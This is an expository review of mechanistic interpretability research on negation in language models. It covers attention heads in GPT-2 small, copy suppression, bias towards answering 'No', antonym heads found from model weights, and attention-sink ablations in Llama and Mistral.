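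They then tried the top eight heads on xNot360, a public set of 360 sentence pairs with more varied wording. This time, switching the heads off lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative outputs raised it to 0.764. They suggest that in the templates the heads favour affirmative statements, so removing them helps the model respect the negation, while in natural text the heads strengthen words like "not". This explanation requires a higher score to mean better handling of negation, which contradicts the paper's definition of failure. The eight heads also hardly matter on these sentences, since a change of 0.007 makes the target word only 0.7% more likely after the negation.

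The results could also reflect differences between the prompts other than negation. In a prompt like "The frog cannot", the last token is the negation itself, while in the affirmative version it is "can". Swapping a head's output at that position swaps everything the head does differently for the two words, including any response to grammar or word frequency. A pair such as "can not" and "can also" would have helped to separate these effects from negation. The researchers also set aside 1,540 sentences about capitals and 999 about jobs to test other templates, but report no results for them.

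L5H11 therefore seems to affect how GPT-2 small continues one type of negated sentence, probably by working against the negation. Al Mofael and colleagues did not examine where it attends, what its OV circuit writes, or what it does in text without negation.

### Searching GPT-2's features for negation

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small without looking for any particular skill. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits an internal vector into many features, few of them active at once. One feature might be active only when the text is about pets, for example. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on the joined-up outputs of its 12 heads. Every feature then has a direction made of 12 slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes:

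$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Here $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$. For each head, Krzyzanowski read through the ten features with the largest share and looked for a common theme.

L2H0 was the closest match to a negation head. Its features involve short phrases after "not", "never", "just" and "more". Since "just" and "more" don't negate anything, L2H0 seems to respond to a wider class of small words. L8H5 responds to paired constructions, including "neither C nor D" and "not only Z", but also "either A or B".

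Kissane and colleagues do not include L5H11 or L4H4 in their list of notable heads, assuming that both studies count from 0. This is only weak evidence against a role in negation, because the list also omits L10H7, whose main function other researchers had already worked out in detail, and the method misses functions that several heads share.

The researchers estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different jobs, because only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features. They checked this on L10H2 without the autoencoder. Removing L10H2 damaged both digit copying and predicting the ends of web addresses more than removing any other head in layer 10. If L5H11 does play a part in negation, it probably does other things as well.

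One feature from their layer-5 autoencoder is labelled "negation or denial phrases" on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, but it offers little independent support for a negation head in that layer. A language model wrote the label automatically, and nothing on the page supports it. The page records no activations in a sample of about 4.7 million tokens, and the words the feature would promote most include "Burnett", "unequivocally" and "churn". The layer's 12 heads also contribute almost equally to the feature. L5H11's share is 0.08, compared with 0.083 for an even split.

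Neuronpedia has a similar label, "negations and negated actions", for a feature of the residual stream just after layer 5. Even if the label is accurate, the feature could just reflect the presence of "not", and it doesn't identify a head.

In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for negation as a logical operation. GPT-2 small scored close to chance on their artificial logic problems. It relied on which words were in the prompt, regardless of how they were combined. This is compatible with the positive scores for capitals, since a model can make "France" less likely whenever "not" is nearby without being able to work out what a negated statement implies.

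They had more success with Gemma-2-27B, a much larger Google model, which they tested with made-up words so that it couldn't rely on knowledge of the world. They found a small set of features in layer 10 that were active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-", and changing these features reversed the model's logical state. Switching off features in early layers weakened the later ones by about 40%. This is better evidence of a general representation of negation than anything in GPT-2 small, but the features are in the residual stream, so the result does not identify particular heads.

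### Copy suppression in L10H7

L10H7, the best-understood head in GPT-2 small, makes words less likely, but it has no special connection with "not". *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "All's fair in love and" to illustrate what the head does.

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the prompt.
2. L10H7 attends from the last word back to "love", because the model is currently predicting it.
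3. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which helps the right word, "war".

Suppose that before L10H7 acts, "love" has a logit of 12.0 and "war" 11.5. If the head lowers "love" by 1.0, "war" moves from 0.5 behind to 0.5 ahead and becomes about 1.6 times as likely as "love".

McDougall and colleagues found both halves of this mechanism in the head's weights. For each word in the vocabulary, they built a query for the QK circuit from the prediction of that word. For 95.72% of words, the query matched the word itself better than any other. In the OV circuit, they found that in 84.70% of cases, attending to a word made its logit one of the ten that fell most.

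Weights show what a head could do, so they also measured how much of its actual effect this mechanism explains. They stripped the head down until it could do little else. It could read only from the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly, and it could only lower the logits of those words. They replaced the rest of its output with an average. Then they compared the stripped-down head with no working head at all:

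$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. If removing the head gave a divergence of 0.100 and stripping it down gave 0.0231, the mechanism would explain 76.9% of the head's effect. The reported average over a large sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data is also 76.9%. This is a percentage of the head's direct effect on the output, not of the words at which L10H7 suppresses a repeat.

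Restricting only where the head could read from preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore comes from outputs other than suppressing the word it attends to. In a post about the work, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers instead say their main limitation is that they don't fully understand the head's query. When they reduced the query to the model's current word predictions, they could explain less of the head's behavior.

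Even so, this evidence for the head's main function is far stronger than any produced for L5H11, because it covers ordinary text and connects the head's input to its output.

McDougall and colleagues call L10H7 a "Negative Head", a term easily confused with "negation head". Earlier researchers had noticed that it made the right answer less likely in narrow tests, such as the sentences about John and Mary. In those sentences, other heads predict "Mary", and L10H7 partly suppresses that prediction because "Mary" has already appeared.

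This suppression also explains some of the compensation that can hide a head's effect in an ablation. When McDougall and colleagues switched off the three main heads that copy the right name, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, had less to suppress, so they lowered that name's score less. This change made up 39% of the compensation by later heads.

Copy suppression could also mislead a study of negation. After "My car isn't red, it's", the model may well predict "red" again. L10H7 would then lower "red", and anyone who tested only negated sentences might mistake it for a negation head. Running the same test on "My car is red, it's" would check for this, because the head should behave in much the same way there. Copy suppression cannot lower "fly" after "The bird can not", because L10H7 has no earlier "fly" to attend to. Larger models seem to use suppression as one part of processing negation,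 according to *How Language Models Process Negation*, but the relevant heads in those models respond to the negated phrase.

Researchers are not certain why training produces heads like L10H7. One theory, from McDougall and colleagues, is that these heads correct earlier parts of the model that copy too readily. McDougall and colleagues proposed looking at saved copies of models from different stages of training. Dahiya and Blondin have since studied the order of events in Pythia, a family of models with published snapshots from throughout training, in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026).

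The test sentences were like the one about John and Mary, in which the name that appears twice is the wrong answer. At training step 2,000 of 143,000, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of sentences, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages improved the logit difference by 0.804. The head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was barely doing so at this step, and gave that name less than 1% of its attention.

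Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the finished head's weights into the early model, and did the same in two larger Pythia models. This recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the models made by the end of training. The order of events fits the theory that suppression develops to correct excessive copying. But the Pythia head may not be the same kind of head as L10H7, because it lowers the logit of the wrong name in this task while L10H7 lowers that of the right one, and Dahiya and Blondin selected the Pythia head only for its effect on names.

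### Heads biased towards answering "No"

Research on yes-or-no questions uses "negative" in another sense, to describe a bias toward answering "No". Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, studied versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. On hard questions, these models often said "No" when the right answer was "Yes". The question need not contain negation; a typical one asks what 1+1 is and whether the answer is 2.

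Each prompt began with an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No". Yu and colleagues looked for heads that attended more to the "No" in this instruction than to the "Yes", and gave each head a Negative Attention Score:

$$\mathrm{NAS} = \sum_{i} \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\,\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

$A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to the word "No", and the sum runs over the tokens after the instruction. If a token has attention weights of 20% on "No" and 5% on "Yes", it adds 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35, to the sum. If the weights were reversed, it would subtract the same amount.

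The total score across a model's heads correlated with the model's confidence in answering "No" (0.36 to 0.63). The top 100 heads overlapped by 74 to 80% across general-knowledge, mathematical and logical questions, so the heads' preference for "No" depends little on the subject of the question. It may not depend on the meaning of "No" either, because the instruction names "No" second, and a head that favours the later of two options would also score highly.

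Yu and colleagues then retrained the query and key weights of the highest-scoring heads, up to 30 per model. For training, they used questions that the model could answer in open form but had wrongly answered "No". On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama's recall rose from 0.795 to 0.875, so it recognised more of the cases where "Yes" was right. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 0.871 to 0.877.

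On mathematical problems, recall rose from 0.336 to 0.838, but accuracy rose only from 0.537 to 0.545. If "Yes" was right for about half of these questions, the share of "Yes" answers rose from roughly 29% to 79%. Here the retraining seems to have replaced a bias towards "No" with one towards "Yes". The experiment shows that changing these heads can change how often a model says "No", but it is weaker evidence that the heads caused the original bias, because the training always rewarded "Yes".

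A follow-up makes a connection with negation even less likely. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked the same questions in two formats. The first required "Yes" or "No", and the second offered two written-out options. In all four models they compared, including GPT-4o, the preference for the negative answer was weaker in the second format, so the models favoured the word "No" more than the negative conclusion. The bias was strongest when the models lacked the knowledge to answer, which suggests that "No" is partly a default.

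Later findings differ on how general the bias is. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" in every model it tested on yes-or-no questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "Yes" and others strongly towards "No".

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also varied the wording of the question. With plain questions, the models leaned towards "No" in every combination of model and language. When the question contained a negation, the lean reversed in 19 of 48 combinations. A head that favoured "No" equally in every prompt could not cause those reversals on its own.

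## Llama 3.1, Pythia and GPT-2 XL: heads that supply a word's opposite

"Not hot" often suggests "cold", so a head that attends to "hot" and makes "cold" more likely is a candidate for a negation head. Researchers have found such heads in models of many sizes, mostly by examining the weights without running the models on any text. The weights show which words a head would make more likely if it attended to "hot", but not whether "not" affects what the head does.

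### From weights to a table of words

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) introduced a method called MAPS and applied it to every head in six models. For each head, MAPS computes the same kind of word-by-word table that researchers had built from the OV circuits of one- and two-layer models.

Suppose a head gives all its attention to one word, $s$. The weighted sum in the head's formula then has a single term, so the head's output is the vector for $s$ multiplied by $W_V W_O$, or $W_{VO}$ for short. For the vector, MAPS uses the word's embedding $e_s$, the list of numbers with which the model first represents it. Multiplying the output by the model's output matrix $U$ turns it into a change in the logit of every word. Doing this for all words at once gives

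$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U, \qquad M_{s,t} = e_s\,W_{VO}\,u_t$$

where $E$ holds the embeddings of all words and $u_t$ is the column of $U$ for word $t$. Each entry is the amount by which the head raises or lowers $t$ when it attends only to $s$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

In an invented example, each word has a vector of three numbers. The first is 1 at the high end of a scale and −1 at the low end. The second is 1 for temperature words, and the third is 1 for size words. "Hot" is then (1, 1, 0), "cold" (−1, 1, 0), "big" (1, 0, 1) and "small" (−1, 0, 1). Let $U$ use the same vectors, and let $W_{VO}$ reverse the first number and keep the others:

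$$(1,\,1,\,0)\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = (-1,\,1,\,0)$$

The head has turned "hot" into the vector for "cold". The first row of $M$ contains the dot product of this vector with each word's vector. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Word the head reads | hot | cold | big | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| cold | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
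| big | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| small | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In the row for "hot", "cold" scores highest. "Small" comes second because it is also at the low end of a scale.

The head turns "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", and adding a fixed vector could not do both. Todd and colleagues point out that if adding some vector to "hot" gave "cold", adding the same vector to "cold" would have to give "hot". Adding it twice would then change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero. A matrix can do both because it can reverse one direction and leave the others unchanged.

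To account for some of the changes that earlier layers make to a head's input, Elhelo and Geva passed each embedding through the model's first MLP layer, which processes every token separately. They skipped this step for Llama 3.1 70B, where the results were better without it.

### Antonyms in six models

Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations between words, including country to capital, word to first letter, English to French and word to antonym. A head's relation score is the share of word pairs for which the second word is among the $k$ highest entries in the first word's row:

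$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \mathrm{top}_k(M_s)\,\right]$$

$D_R$ is the list of pairs for relation $R$, and $M_s$ is the row for $s$. For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary contains more variants of each word. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. For antonyms in Llama 3.1, this threshold is 14 of 91 pairs, so a head can qualify even if it misses most opposites.

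Chance would rarely produce even 14 hits, though, because each opposite has to be in the top 25 of about 130,000 words. Elhelo and Geva also scored random matrices with the same average and spread as the real weights. In five of the models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

Every relation also has a suppressive variant, which is tested using the lowest entries in each row instead of the highest. A head that suppresses antonyms makes "cold" less likely when it attends to "hot". The same test for names identifies L10H7, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small.

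The table shows the results for antonyms. The last two columns compare the scores from the weights with the heads' behavior on real prompts.

| Model | Antonym heads | Heads that suppress antonyms | Highest antonym score | Correlation, word alone | Correlation, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 12 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Phi-2 | 15 | 4 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
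| Pythia 6.9B | 11 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 12B | 15 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about hot", used the logit lens to convert each head's output at "hot" into words, and scored it on the same pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, these scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the scores computed from the heads' weights when each head could attend only to the word itself, and 0.86 when it could attend to the whole prompt. So heads that look like antonym heads from their weights tend to write opposites when they run.

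These correlations show less about whether the model uses those opposites. The prompt "This is a document about hot" gives the model no particular reason to predict "cold", and the test doesn't measure what the model predicts. A head's behavior can also depend heavily on the prompt. L8H11 in GPT-2 small has a score of 0.88 for copying names when the score is calculated from its weights. Its output scored only 0.23 on the "document" prompt, but 0.92 after two examples of a name followed by the same name.

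Ablation would be a better test, but Elhelo and Geva ran it on 13 relations that did not include antonyms. The results varied so much between relations that the antonym heads might matter a great deal or hardly at all. Removing the 75 heads with the highest scores for capitals lowered Pythia 12B's accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads left it at 95%. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 175 heads for comparatives ("big" to "bigger") lowered accuracy only from 98% to 85%, and removing 154 heads for pronouns had no effect. These sets also included many heads below the 15% threshold, since only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass it for capitals.

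### A smaller study that did remove antonym heads

The LessWrong forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* does include an ablation. It covers 13 models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters, including several from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It computes the same kind of table for 54 pairs of opposites, using only those 108 words, and counts how often a word's opposite has the highest score in its row. For the best head in Pythia-1B, L9H1, this was true of just over 60% of words. Some of its errors were reasonable, such as "soft" as the opposite of "loud", which the list paired with "quiet".

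Guessing among 108 words would succeed less than 1% of the time, but that baseline is too low because the author also found "category induction" heads, which raise both a word and its opposite. In the invented example, such a head would set the first number to zero and keep the other two, so "hot" would raise "hot" and "cold" equally. If small differences then decided which came first, the head could score around 50% without distinguishing a word from its opposite.

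The better evidence for L9H1 is a plot of its whole table, in which opposites stand out but the words themselves do not. The author judged from such plots that 11 of the 13 models had antonym heads. In the two smallest Pythia models, the top heads were category heads.

The author also looked at the eigenvalues of $W_{VO}$, which describe how the matrix stretches or reverses vectors along particular directions. The invented head has eigenvalues of −1, 1 and 1, and the −1 turns "hot" into "cold". In L9H1 and most of the other top heads, the largest eigenvalues were negative, and in L9H1 they were close to 1 in size. The author suggests that these negative eigenvalues reverse meaning, but attempts to isolate the corresponding directions were inconclusive. A head that lowers the logit of whatever word it reads, without supplying an antonym, can also have negative eigenvalues.

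The author gave four models a list of opposites, one pair per line, and measured how well they predicted the second word of each pair. Replacing the top antonym head's output with its average generally made these predictions much worse, and in two of the four models it hurt them more than ablating any other head. This is direct evidence that some antonym heads help a model supply opposites. But the list used the same words that had identified the heads. The author also did not test other kinds of pairs, such as countries and capitals, so the effect could come partly from a more general role in continuing a list.

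### When the heads act

Neither study explains how a model comes to use these heads when it has to produce an opposite. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues investigated this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They gave the model the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", which it completes with "grand" ("large"). A limited set of heads carried out the step from "small" to "large".

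They then weakened features related to "opposite" on the query side of these heads. The model became much less likely to answer "grand" and began to predict words closer to "petit", such as "faible" ("weak"). Weakening features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore seem to attend to an adjective when the prompt calls for an opposite. MAPS leaves out this half of the mechanism. However, Kamath and colleagues tested it on a single prompt and warn that the heads probably do other things elsewhere.

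Other parts of a model also contain information about opposites. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognise how two words are related in sentences such as "The word hot relates to cold". Antonymy was the easiest of the four relations to detect, with accuracy at the best layer of 68% in Pythia-70M, 73% in GPT-2 and 98% in Llama 3.1 8B. The signal was stronger in the MLP layers and the residual stream than in the output of the attention heads. However, both words were already in the sentence, so the probes tested whether a pair of opposites could be recognised rather than whether the model could produce the missing one.

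### Several relations in one head

Many of the heads that MAPS identifies implement more than one relation. Elhelo and Geva counted heads whose relations, including suppressive ones, spanned at least two of four categories: knowledge, language, translation and simple algorithms. A head that supplied both antonyms and capital cities would count. Of the heads with at least one relation, 38% did so in GPT-2 XL, 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models.

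Elhelo and Geva conclude that smaller models tend to put more relations into one head. They do not explain why, and size may not be the cause. The share is the same in Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, even though the larger Llama has almost nine times as many parameters. It differs only between families, which also differ in training data and vocabulary.

GPT-2 XL is smaller than Pythia 6.9B but has more heads that combine categories. This isn't because it has fewer heads to share the work, since it has 1,200 and Pythia 6.9B has 1,024. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the trend, and Elhelo and Geva suggest that its architecture may be responsible. Groups of heads in Llama 3.1 share their keys and values, and heads in the same group often implement the same or similar relations.

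A head can also help on one task and hurt performance on another. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models prompts such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the label is A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. Wang found that some heads pushed the models toward the right label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed them away from it. In Pythia-410M, switching off six cancellers raised accuracy on one family of rules from 54.6% to 61.4%.

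When Wang gave the same model antonym prompts, one group of cancellers supported the right answer, and L11H4, a head in that group, also did so on its own. On prompts about capital cities, the group again worked against the right answer, while L11H4 had little effect. A researcher who tested L11H4 only on antonyms could easily call it an antonym head, but would call it a canceller after testing it only on the number rules.

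### Why an opposite is not a negation

An antonym head can make a word's opposite more likely without a negation in the prompt. "The opposite of hot is" has no negation cue, but the correct next word is the antonym that the head supplies. A head that attended to "hot" in "The soup is hot" would also make "cold" more likely, although nothing in the sentence reverses its meaning. The table $M$ cannot show whether a head treats "hot" and "not hot" differently, because it has rows for "not" and "hot" but none for "not hot".

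The head would count as processing negation only if it responded differently to "hot" when "not" applies to it. Kamath and colleagues' experiment could test this if the prompt contained "not" instead of "opposite". One MAPS prompt template does contain a negation (for example, "No hot means no"), but Elhelo and Geva do not report its results separately.

Even a head that passed this test would often give the wrong answer. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) separates opposites with nothing between them, such as "dead" and "alive", from opposites with degrees between them, such as "hot" and "cold". "Not dead" means "alive", but soup that is not hot may be warm or lukewarm.

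In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 participants placed phrases on scales such as cold to hot. Adding "not" moved their ratings towards the opposite adjective but never all the way. The cursor first moved slightly towards the adjective itself, then turned towards its opposite about 0.7 seconds after the adjective appeared, which suggests that participants interpreted the negated phrases in two steps.

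Negation also affects the two adjectives in an antonym pair differently. *Shallowly accurate but deeply confused* (Hénot-Mortier, 2024) discusses how "He is not tall" suggests he is fairly short, while "He is not short" doesn't suggest he is fairly tall. An antonym head that maps "tall" to "short" and "short" to "tall" equally well would not capture this difference. Hénot-Mortier tested four older models on 107 pairs of adjectives, using sentences such as "He is not tall. She too is short." Three of the models, including GPT-2 Large and BERT, assigned lower surprisal to this order than to the reverse, which people also find more surprising. Word frequency may explain part of the difference.

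Many words have no opposite. Someone who is not French could be Spanish, Kenyan or Japanese, so no single word in the row for "French" would be the right one to raise. To handle "not French", a model has to rule out one nationality and keep the others possible, which is closer to building a representation of "not Y" than to looking up an antonym.

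## Llama 3.1 and Mistral: how "not gas" becomes "solid"

No single word is the opposite of "amphibian", so a model completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" has the same problem as with "not French". In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), Zhejian Zhou and colleagues considered two hypotheses about how two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, arrive at an answer such as "dog".

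According to the suppression hypothesis, heads at the end of the prompt attend to "amphibian" and lower the logits of related words such as "frog", which leaves "dog" with the highest logit. This resembles copy suppression in GPT-2 small, except that the heads would respond to the negated phrase. According to the construction hypothesis, the model builds a vector for the whole phrase "not an amphibian", and that vector raises the logits of "dog" and other animals that aren't amphibians. For "not gas", the vector would raise the logits of "solid" and "liquid".

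The model's answer alone doesn't show whether negation lowered the logit of the negated word or raised the logit of an alternative. Suppose "frog" would have a logit of 12 and "dog" 10 without the negation. Lowering "frog" by 3 puts "dog" ahead by 10 to 9, and raising "dog" by 3 puts it ahead by 13 to 12, so the logit difference is 1 in both cases. A model could also use both methods at once. Researchers have to examine the attention layers' outputs to tell which it uses.

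### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of factual questions by hand and used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162 pairs, on subjects such as animals, sports, materials and operating systems. Each pair has a negated version and an affirmative version, which has "indeed" in place of "not", so the two can be compared word by word. Each pair appears in four wordings, including "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:" and "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is", which makes 648 pairs of prompts.

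Every pair comes with one right answer for each version, such as "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The measurements use the difference between their logits:

$$\Delta(P) = \mathrm{logit}_P(\text{dog}) - \mathrm{logit}_P(\text{frog})$$

The model is accurate on the negated prompt if $\Delta(P_{\text{not}}) > 0$, meaning that it prefers "dog" to "frog". It is sensitive to the negation if $\Delta(P_{\text{not}}) > \Delta(P_{\text{indeed}})$, meaning that "not" moves it towards "dog" by any amount. The following logits are invented:

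| Prompt | frog | dog | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 14.0 | 9.0 | −5.0 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 11.0 | 10.5 | −0.5 |

"Frog" is about 148 times as likely as "dog" with "indeed", but only 1.6 times as likely with "not". The change is large and in the right direction, but the wrong answer, "frog", is still more likely with "not", so this pair counts as sensitive and inaccurate.

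Llama-3.1 scored 50.5% for accuracy on the 648 negated prompts (about 327 prompts) and 97.4% for sensitivity (about 631). In at least 304 pairs, therefore, "not" moved Llama towards the right answer but not far enough. Llama could not have shifted in the right direction so consistently by ignoring "not" and guessing, even though its accuracy is about what a coin toss would give.

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass because it counts a shift of 0.01 the same as a shift of 5. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely than it would be in a plain sentence. Zhou and colleagues checked that their choice of answers mattered by replacing the two answers in each pair with arbitrary words, 500 times for each model. The average shift was larger with the real answers than in any of the repeats. But a model that only makes the most typical answer less likely whenever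 "not" is nearby, as GPT-2 small may do with countries, would also pass this check.

The accuracy score could be too low if "dog" was a poor choice among many acceptable animals, so the researchers had GPT-4o list five one-word answers for each prompt and compared the average logits. Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose only to 54.6%, against 95.5% on affirmative ones. Across six models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy on negated prompts ranged from 52.8% to 64.2%, while sensitivity was always above 97%.

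Models may do worse still when they have to produce their own answer. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B questions with and without a negation. When they added a negation to questions the model had answered correctly, it changed its answer only 28.9% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions are different, but testing models with a choice between "dog" and "frog" probably understates the problem.

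### Switching off attention with an attention sink

If Llama registers "not" in nearly every prompt, something later in the model may be overriding it. Zhou and colleagues looked for this with an ablation they call Attention Sink. At the last token, where the model forms its answer, they let attention read only the first token and the last token itself.

The method relies on a common tendency in large models to give most attention to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges* (2024) traces this tendency partly to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere, and the first token can absorb it with little effect on the head's output. In the paper's experiments, models of up to 1 billion parameters did not develop the tendency when softmax was replaced with a function that lacks this constraint. Barbero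 and colleagues argue that the tendency also benefits the model by preventing it from mixing too much information between tokens.

Suppose a head at the end of the prompt gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 20% to "amphibian", 5% to "not" and 5% to the last token. The ablation leaves only the first and last tokens, and their weights are rescaled to 93% and 7%. The head can no longer bring in information from "amphibian" or "not", but its output is close to what it produces when it is idle. Setting the output to zero would put the model in a less usual state.

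Zhou and colleagues applied this to every attention layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, leaving the rest of the model running, and tried each possible starting layer. For comparison, they applied the logit lens at each layer, which in effect removes all later attention and MLP layers. The table gives the best result for each method, with layers counted from 1.

| Model | Number of layers | Sink starts at layer | Accuracy with attention sink (%) | Lens applied at layer | Accuracy with logit lens (%) |
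|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 21 | 68.7 | 21 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 17 | 67.8 | 30 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 27 | 66.1 | 27 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 18 | 65.9 | 17 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 23 | 65.4 | 24 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 28 | 64.2 | 25 | 59.6 |

Llama's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8%, and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. An ablation that only scrambled the models' answers would have moved both towards 50%, so late attention must have been pushing the models towards the wrong answer. Accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to normal when the sink started at these layers, so the models could still distinguish, for example, a frog from a dog.

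Zhou and colleagues call the late attention a shortcut. It seems to promote an answer associated with "amphibian" without properly accounting for "not". A similar effect appears when a prompt forbids a word. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues studied instructions such as "do not mention X" and found middle-layer heads that amplified the forbidden word.

The ablation helped, but nearly a third of Llama's answers were still wrong. The researchers also chose the best starting layer on the same prompts they used for the score, which slightly inflates it. The ablation may have helped the two Qwen models much less than it helped Mistral. Without it, both Qwen models already scored about 64% on the version of the test with five answers per prompt. Scores on that version are typically within six points of those on the original, so the Qwen models probably had less room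 to improve.

It is also uncertain whether the shortcut is the root cause of the failures. Yoon and colleagues attribute failures to a correction that is too weak, which they note differs from Zhou and colleagues' account of a competing mechanism. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with an ablation. In the invented example, "frog" leads "dog" by 0.5 on the negated prompt. Either removing a late head that adds 1.0 to "frog" or strengthening the effect of "not" by 1.0 would fix the answer, so a successful fix doesn't show which explanation is correct.

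### When the bias appears in training

An accuracy near 50% could come from random answers, or from a systematic pull towards the affirmative answer that "not" overcomes about half the time. Zhou and colleagues looked for this pull in checkpoints from OLMo-2's training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose and levelled off. Random guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so during the dip OLMo-2 was reliably choosing the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut attention formed at this stage.

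There is a simpler explanation, which needs no special shortcut. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, found that larger models sometimes do worse on negated questions before they do better. They split the task into answering the underlying question and understanding the negation. The first ability improved steadily with scale, while the second stayed low and then improved sharply. A simple version of this idea for a choice between two answers is

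$$\text{accuracy} = a\,n + (1-a)(1-n)$$

where $a$ is the chance that the model knows which animal is the amphibian and $n$ is the chance that it applies "not". The second term is there because a model that gets the fact wrong and also ignores "not" ends up with the right answer.

| Stage (invented numbers) | a | n | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Knows the facts, mostly ignores "not" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
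| Knows the facts, often applies "not" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The dip appears because the model learns about frogs before it learns to make full use of "not". This is consistent with OLMo-2's early sensitivity to negation, because sensitivity requires only a shift in the right direction. A model can shift slightly on every prompt and still choose "frog" on most of them. The checkpoints are good evidence of a systematic bias, but much weaker evidence that particular heads formed to produce it. Repeating the ablation on each checkpoint would show whether late attention was already responsible for the bias during the dip.

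### "Not" reaches the negated phrase

Zhou and colleagues traced how the correct answer arises in Llama and Mistral. The process starts at the negated phrase. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of "amphibian" in both versions of each prompt, at every layer, and reduced each vector to two numbers that captured as much of the variation as possible. They used nine tenths of the data to find the direction that best separated "not" from "indeed", and tested it on the remaining tenth. By layer 4, this direction separated the two almost perfectly.

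This probe shows a little more than most because the two prompts are identical through "amphibian" except for one earlier word, "not" or "indeed". Some heads in the first four layers must therefore have moved information about that word to "amphibian". The probe can't show which heads did this, or whether the model later uses the information.

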